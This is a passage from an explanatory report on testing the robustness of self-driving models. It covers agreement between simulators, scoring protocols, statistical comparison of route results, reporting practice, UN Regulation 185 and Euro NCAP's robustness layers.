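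Across three lane-keeping models, an average of only 47% of the failures found with a single simulator also occurred in all three simulators. Searching with two simulators at once raised the average to 70%. The researchers regard a failure in all three simulators as a true defect in the driving model and other failures as products of the simulator. This is a reasonable working rule, but if the car leaves the road only in the most realistic simulator, that failure may well be genuine. Simulators can also produce the same result because they share a simplification.

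Overall agreement can also be misleading, because most tests are easy. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) used 592 scenarios to compare detailed simulators with faster ones that supply the true positions of objects and simplify vehicle motion. The two kinds agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for another, but mostly because both showed a pass. Both showed a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios. When at least one showed a failure, both did in fewer than one case in ten.

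The researchers later reran a sample of tests in the detailed simulators after they had passed in the simple ones. Of the emergency braking tests, 20% failed. A team that wants to confirm a result in a second simulator should therefore count agreement on failures separately.

### One model, two driving scores

Scoring rules can change a result as much as randomness does. The driving score averages the completed share of each route, $R_i$, after multiplying it by a penalty $p_{ij}$ for each violation:

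$$\text{driving score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i \prod_j p_{ij}$$

In their comparison of NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, Wang and colleagues describe two ways of calculating a car's score on Bench2Drive's routes. The CARLA v2 protocol multiplies the score by 0.7 for each slow-driving violation. The Bench2Drive protocol measures speed separately and has a looser time limit. A car that finishes its route with three slow-driving violations and no others scores 34 under the first protocol and 100 under the second.

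Published scores for four models show the effect:

| Model | CARLA v2 protocol | Bench2Drive protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Hydra-NeXt | 65.89 | 73.86 |
| Hydra-MDP | 52.80 | 59.95 |
| VAD | 39.42 | 42.35 |
| UniAD | 37.72 | 45.81 |

Hydra-NeXt gains 8 points without driving any better. VAD beats UniAD under one protocol but loses to it under the other. Wang and colleagues took these scores from several papers, so differences between runs may be part of the reason.

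One table lists TCP's score as 23.63 under the CARLA v2 protocol, whereas *Fail2Drive* gives its Bench2Drive score as 59.9. The v2 protocol raises the other models' scores by only 3 to 8 points, so the two tables probably refer to different versions of TCP. A model's name and the term "driving score" are too imprecise for another team to know what to reproduce.

### Is 61% better than 55%?

If a model succeeds on a share $p$ of $n$ independent routes, the standard error of that share is

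$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 routes, the standard error is about 5 points for both TransFuser++, at 61%, and SimLingo, at 55%. If the two had driven separate sets of routes, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points, and the 95% interval for the difference would run from −8 to +20 points. The 6-point lead could easily be due to the choice of routes.

Each model would need about 1,060 separate routes to give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 6 points. The CARLA runs of Foster and colleagues took 13 minutes on average, so 1,060 runs would take almost ten days per model on one machine.

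*Fail2Drive* ran every model with three seeds, which gives 300 runs on the unfamiliar routes but still only 100 routes. A car that hits the hay bales in one run will probably hit them in the next. If $\rho$ is the correlation between repeated runs on the same route and $r$ is the number of repeats, the standard error becomes

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\cdot\frac{1+(r-1)\rho}{r}}$$

With a correlation of 0.8, three repeats reduce the standard error from 5.0 points to 4.6, and 100 repeats reduce it only to about 4.5. Three hundred different routes would reduce it to 2.9. Repeats are still worthwhile because they show how much of a result on these routes comes from the simulator's randomness, but they don't show how much a model's score would change if its developers retrained it.

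A count of 100 routes may overstate the evidence, because Fail2Drive's unfamiliar routes come from 17 classes of scenario, and a model that fails on one blocked road is likely to fail on the others. For a claim about new kinds of situation, the effective sample size is closer to 17 than to 100.

Comparing the models route by route helps, since a hard route is often hard for both. Suppose each model drives the same 100 routes once, TransFuser++ alone succeeds on 11, and SimLingo alone succeeds on 5. On the other 84, both succeed or both fail, so those routes don't help show which model is better. If the models were equally good, each of the 16 remaining routes would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 11 to 5 would occur 21% of the time. The chance would be 7% for a split of 7 to 1 and 3% for 6 to 0, which is below the usual limit of 5%. With several runs per route, a team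 should average the results for each route before comparing the models.

Mallak and Maalouf use paired tests of this kind, matching both routes and seeds. In CARLA, matching seeds helps less because the same seed can produce different pedestrians, but matching routes still works.

Mallak and Maalouf also apply the Holm correction, which guards against chance findings when a study makes many comparisons. Seven models form 21 pairs. If all seven were equally good and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one apparent difference at the 5% level would be 66%.

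Holm's method sorts the $m$ p-values (each the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the models were equal) from smallest to largest. It compares the first with $0.05/m$, the second with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, and stops at the first that is too large. Suppose three comparisons have p-values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04. The first passes because it is below 0.017. The second fails because it is above 0.025, so the third fails too, even though it is below its own threshold of 0.05.

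### A minimum reporting list

A team that publishes a robustness result should give at least the following, along with the declaration of what its method has seen and used:

- the checkpoint and code behind the reported score, and the number of times the team trained the model
- the version of the test set, including any corrections to its labels, or the version of the simulator with its maps and route files
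- the scoring code and the name of the protocol, including time limits and the treatment of slow driving
- how many versions the team scored on the test before choosing one to report
- for simulations, the physics step, the seeds, the hardware and its load, and whether the simulator restarted between routes
- the number of different routes or scenes, the repeats of each, and the result of every run, including any the team discarded
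- an interval for each main score, calculated over routes or scenes, and paired comparisons with the number of comparisons made
- the result on a second test set or in a second simulator, or a statement that the team didn't try one

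## Do safety standards and official tests measure this?

Two official frameworks addressed unfamiliar conditions in 2026, but neither sets a minimum score for perception systems on objects or weather missing from their training data. In June, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for self-driving vehicles. Since January, Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars their star ratings, has scored how well emergency braking and steering work when its standard tests are varied.

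| Framework | Numerical pass mark | Component or vehicle | Can outsiders compare results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN rules | No common one for unfamiliar conditions; manufacturers set their own coverage targets | Vehicle | Hardly, because the measures differ |
| Euro NCAP, changes in how the target moves | Points for matching a predicted result | Vehicle | Yes |
| Euro NCAP, changes in light, weather and appearance | Points, but some loss of performance is acceptable | Vehicle, mostly on the manufacturer's own data | Partly |

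### An argument in place of an exam

The UN forum adopted the same rules twice on 24 June because its members belong to two treaties. Under the older treaty, the rules are UN Regulation 185, and a vehicle from one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes an official who expects the rules to enter into force in January 2027. The United States, China and Canada voted under the other treaty, which has no mutual recognition. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each of those countries decides which parts to put into national law.

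The rules rely more on safety management, a safety case and reports from vehicles in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a co-chair of the drafting group. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The co-chair's description appears in the meeting reports in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum.

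Suppose a company wants approval for a robotaxi that also drives in snow. Assessors audit how the company finds and manages risks. They also examine its safety case, which must show that the car is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver" throughout its operational design domain (ODD), including in snow. Supporting tests take place in simulation, on test tracks and on public roads, and the authority can add its own confirmatory tests. Once the cars are in service, the company must promptly notify the authority of critical events and periodically report broader trends.

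The confirmatory tests are the part most like an exam. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026), a proposed explanation of the rule on these tests, would let assessors choose scenarios using the manufacturer's system description and safety claims. The tests could be simulated, and could be set inside the ODD, at its edge or outside it. Testing outside the ODD is a good way to check whether a car detects that it has left it. But an assessor who starts from the manufacturer's claims will probably not think of an object that the manufacturer overlooked.

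How a company should demonstrate "competent and careful" driving is still undecided. The draft text in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets manufacturers choose and combine approaches, without favoring any of them. The forum may adopt the full guidance in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), so the rules will probably take effect before the guidance is adopted.

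Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, objected to an earlier draft, arguing that comparison with a hypothetical driver is insufficient without objective criteria. It also warned that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. In its survey of 2,130 American adults, 59% strongly supported and 20% somewhat supported a "vision test" to check whether an autonomous vehicle detects and responds to people, vehicles and objects as well as a human driver would.

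Results from a single vision test would be easier to compare than long written safety arguments, but the same test wouldn't suit vehicles with different operational design domains (ODDs). A shuttle on a private campus, for example, doesn't need to recognise a closed freeway ramp. That is a good reason for the UN rules not to require one test for every vehicle, but it doesn't justify using different measures for two robotaxis on the same streets.

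### Full coverage of a list

The rules come closest to addressing unfamiliar conditions where they require "coverage". Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, quotes the relevant paragraphs in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. A manufacturer must explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage", and its tests must include conditions at and beyond the ODD's boundaries. Foretellix concludes that miles driven are not evidence, but the paragraphs it quotes include real-world testing as one of three sources of evidence.

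A coverage figure depends heavily on what the manufacturer counts. A manufacturer might divide its ODD into four kinds of weather, three levels of light, five types of road, six kinds of road user and four speed ranges, which makes 1,440 combinations. Six well-chosen scenarios can include every single condition, giving 100% coverage by that count, but they cover only 0.4% of the combinations. Covering every pair of conditions takes at least 30 scenarios. In Mallak and Maalouf's driving tests, some pairs of changes did far more damage than others, which is a reason to ask for coverage of at least the pairs.

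None of these figures shows what is missing from the lists. If the six kinds of road user don't include animals, the manufacturer can reach full coverage without testing the car's response to one. The UN experts faced a similar problem in May, when the organisation Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user". The draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. UNECE reports that some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and that the group postponed the question.

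In the passages that Foretellix quotes, coverage also refers to the ODD, not the training data. A hundred snow scenarios would count the same for a model trained on Norwegian winters as for one that had never seen snow. The difference may not matter if both pass, but when there are few scenarios, the second model's result deserves more suspicion. An assessor would need to know what each model was trained on to recognize this.

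Reports from vehicles in service can reveal conditions that nobody listed, but only after a car has encountered them. Consumer Reports wants such reports to state whether the car was outside its ODD and how many miles the fleet drove. The mileage matters because ten incidents in snow could mean a dangerous car or a very large fleet. Mileage in snow would be even more useful, since a fleet that rarely drives in snow can have a low overall incident rate and still be unsafe there.

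### Dark clothing, low sun and traffic cones

Euro NCAP's tests are much more specific. They cover cars with a human driver, so they don't show whether a robotaxi is safe, but they apply the same set of variations to every manufacturer. Palao, Schram and colleagues, in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, explain that earlier tests let manufacturers tune their systems to a few fixed situations. One test, in which the car ahead brakes, used to have four cases and now has eleven combinations of speed and seven points of impact.

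Euro NCAP adds "robustness layers" to these wider ranges. Five of them concern decisions and control: the target's speed, acceleration, starting position or heading changes slightly, or a person rather than a robot steers the test car. The manufacturer predicts how its car will perform, and Euro NCAP picks one layer at random for each scenario and checks the prediction on a test track. If the car does worse than predicted, it fails that layer for that scenario.

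The perception layers are closer to the subject of unfamiliar conditions:

| What varies | Examples | Can Euro NCAP request a track test? |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | A goods vehicle for a car, a standing scooter for a bicycle | No |
| Appearance | Different colour, shape or accessories | No |
| Weather | Rain, fog, dirt, ice or moisture | No |
| Low sun | Glare in daytime scenarios | No |
| Darkness | 1 lux, for scenarios normally run by day | Yes |
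| Headlamp glare | A stationary vehicle in the next lane | Yes |
| Clutter | Street furniture or other road users near the target | Yes |
| Obstruction | A different arrangement of the objects that hide the target | Yes |

For all eight, Euro NCAP relies mainly on data that manufacturers collect on real roads. The function should stay available but may lose some performance. The first three rows are the closest to the covariate and semantic shifts that researchers study, and they are among the four that Euro NCAP doesn't check on a track. Using road data for these is practical because a laboratory can't schedule real fog, and real fog on a public road is better evidence than artificial fog on a track. But the manufacturer chooses which recordings to present. The documentation rules require it to describe its datasets and the conditions they cover, which helps assessors more than car buyers.

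Robustness layers also carry little weight. About 80% of the score for frontal collisions comes from the standard range of tests, 10% from the extended range and 10% from all the layers together. Frontal collisions are worth 60 of the 100 points for crash avoidance, according to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*. A car that failed every layer in those scenarios would lose about 6 of the 100 points. Layers count only in scenarios where the car earns at least half of the standard points, so a car can't use them to make up for poor basic performance.

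In early trials with four vehicles, Euro NCAP's laboratories made small changes to a pedestrian test, such as putting the pedestrian in a dark dress or a high-visibility jacket, having two people cross together, and placing traffic cones beside the road. Palao and colleagues report that cones, a parked car or a partly hidden pedestrian greatly reduced the response of some cars that scored well in the unchanged test. Changes in the target's movement caused problems more often than changes in what the sensors saw, though Palao and colleagues think it is too early to rank the two.

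A traffic cone is a familiar object, and Euro NCAP doesn't know what any model was trained on. Its layers measure departures from the published test rather than from the training data, though the two may be close for a system tuned to that test. Euro NCAP also doesn't try to separate perception failures from planning failures, because it sees little value in the distinction for consumers. That is reasonable for a star rating, but an engineer who wants to fix the car needs to know which kind of failure occurred.

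### Published lists and random draws

As with research benchmarks, publishing an official test lets outsiders repeat it but also makes it easier for manufacturers to tune their systems to it. Keeping the scenarios secret prevents this, but a manufacturer whose vehicle fails one can't easily tell whether the test was reasonable, and buyers can't tell what a pass means.

China's industry ministry has drafted a mandatory national standard that adds uniform test scenarios to the UN approach, and was seeking approval for it in June, according to Beijing Daily's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026). If the scenarios are public and every company runs the same ones, outsiders could compare cars in a way that the UN rules don't provide for, but such scenarios would also be the easiest for companies to tune their systems to.

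Euro NCAP publishes the conditions for its robustness tests, but manufacturers don't know which layer the laboratory will draw at random. Its *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) gives the exact conditions, including a pedestrian who crosses at 8 km/h and about 19 pages of layouts for roadside clutter. If a car can't handle one of the five decision and control layers, and each is equally likely to be drawn, the weakness has an 80% chance of being missed in one scenario but only an 11% chance of being missed across ten.

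Random draws normally make it harder to compare cars. If two cars would each pass 80% of all possible tests, and each takes ten tests drawn separately, their results will differ by two or more passes about 39% of the time. Euro NCAP reduces this problem by using the draws to check each manufacturer's predictions rather than to produce the whole score. The UN's confirmatory tests have no common scale, so a company that passes eight of ten may have faced harder tests than one that passes nine.

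A random draw still comes from a published list, and a manufacturer can train on every object in it. To test how cars handle unfamiliar objects, an official test would have to keep some objects secret until test day and replace them once manufacturers had seen them. Cars tested in different years would then face different objects, so their scores would be harder to compare.

### A benchmark score in a safety case

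A company could include a research benchmark result in its safety case under the UN rules. Assessors would have to judge the tests for "coverage, consistency, and relevance", according to a paragraph that Foretellix quotes. Relevance is the first difficulty, because a robotaxi in Phoenix has different cameras and drives on different roads from those in SegmentMeIfYouCan's obstacle track, and it usually has a lidar as well. Its software also changes, so a score from March may not apply to the perception system it runs in June.

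The arithmetic is harder to get around. Let $\lambda$ be the number of unfamiliar obstacles that a car meets in its lane per kilometre, $m$ the share that its perception system misses, and $h$ the share of misses that end in a collision. Then:

$$\text{collisions per kilometre} = \lambda\, m\, h$$

A benchmark provides evidence only about $m$. Suppose a detector finds all 31 types of object in the obstacle track. Even if these were a random sample of everything that can lie on a road, which they aren't, the detector could still miss up to 9% of types, at 95% confidence. If a car meets such an obstacle every 50,000 km and half of the misses end in a collision, a 9% miss rate would mean one collision in about 1.1 million km. If the car met obstacles ten times as often, it would have one collision in about 110,000 km, but the benchmark score would be the same.

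A test would need about 3,000 randomly chosen types, with no misses, to support a claim that the detector misses fewer than one type in 1,000. No driving dataset has close to that many types, so the numerical part of the argument has to rely mainly on other evidence, such as the company's own mileage, a second type of sensor or a lower speed limit.

A bad benchmark result is stronger evidence than a good one. If a detector misses a crate on a dry road in good light, the claim that it finds lost cargo is doubtful unless the company can show that the unfamiliar camera caused the miss. A benchmark's scoring rules can also be more useful to a company than its images. The company could stage obstacles in front of its own sensors, keep those types of obstacle out of the training data, set the alarm threshold before the test and have an outside laboratory choose the objects.
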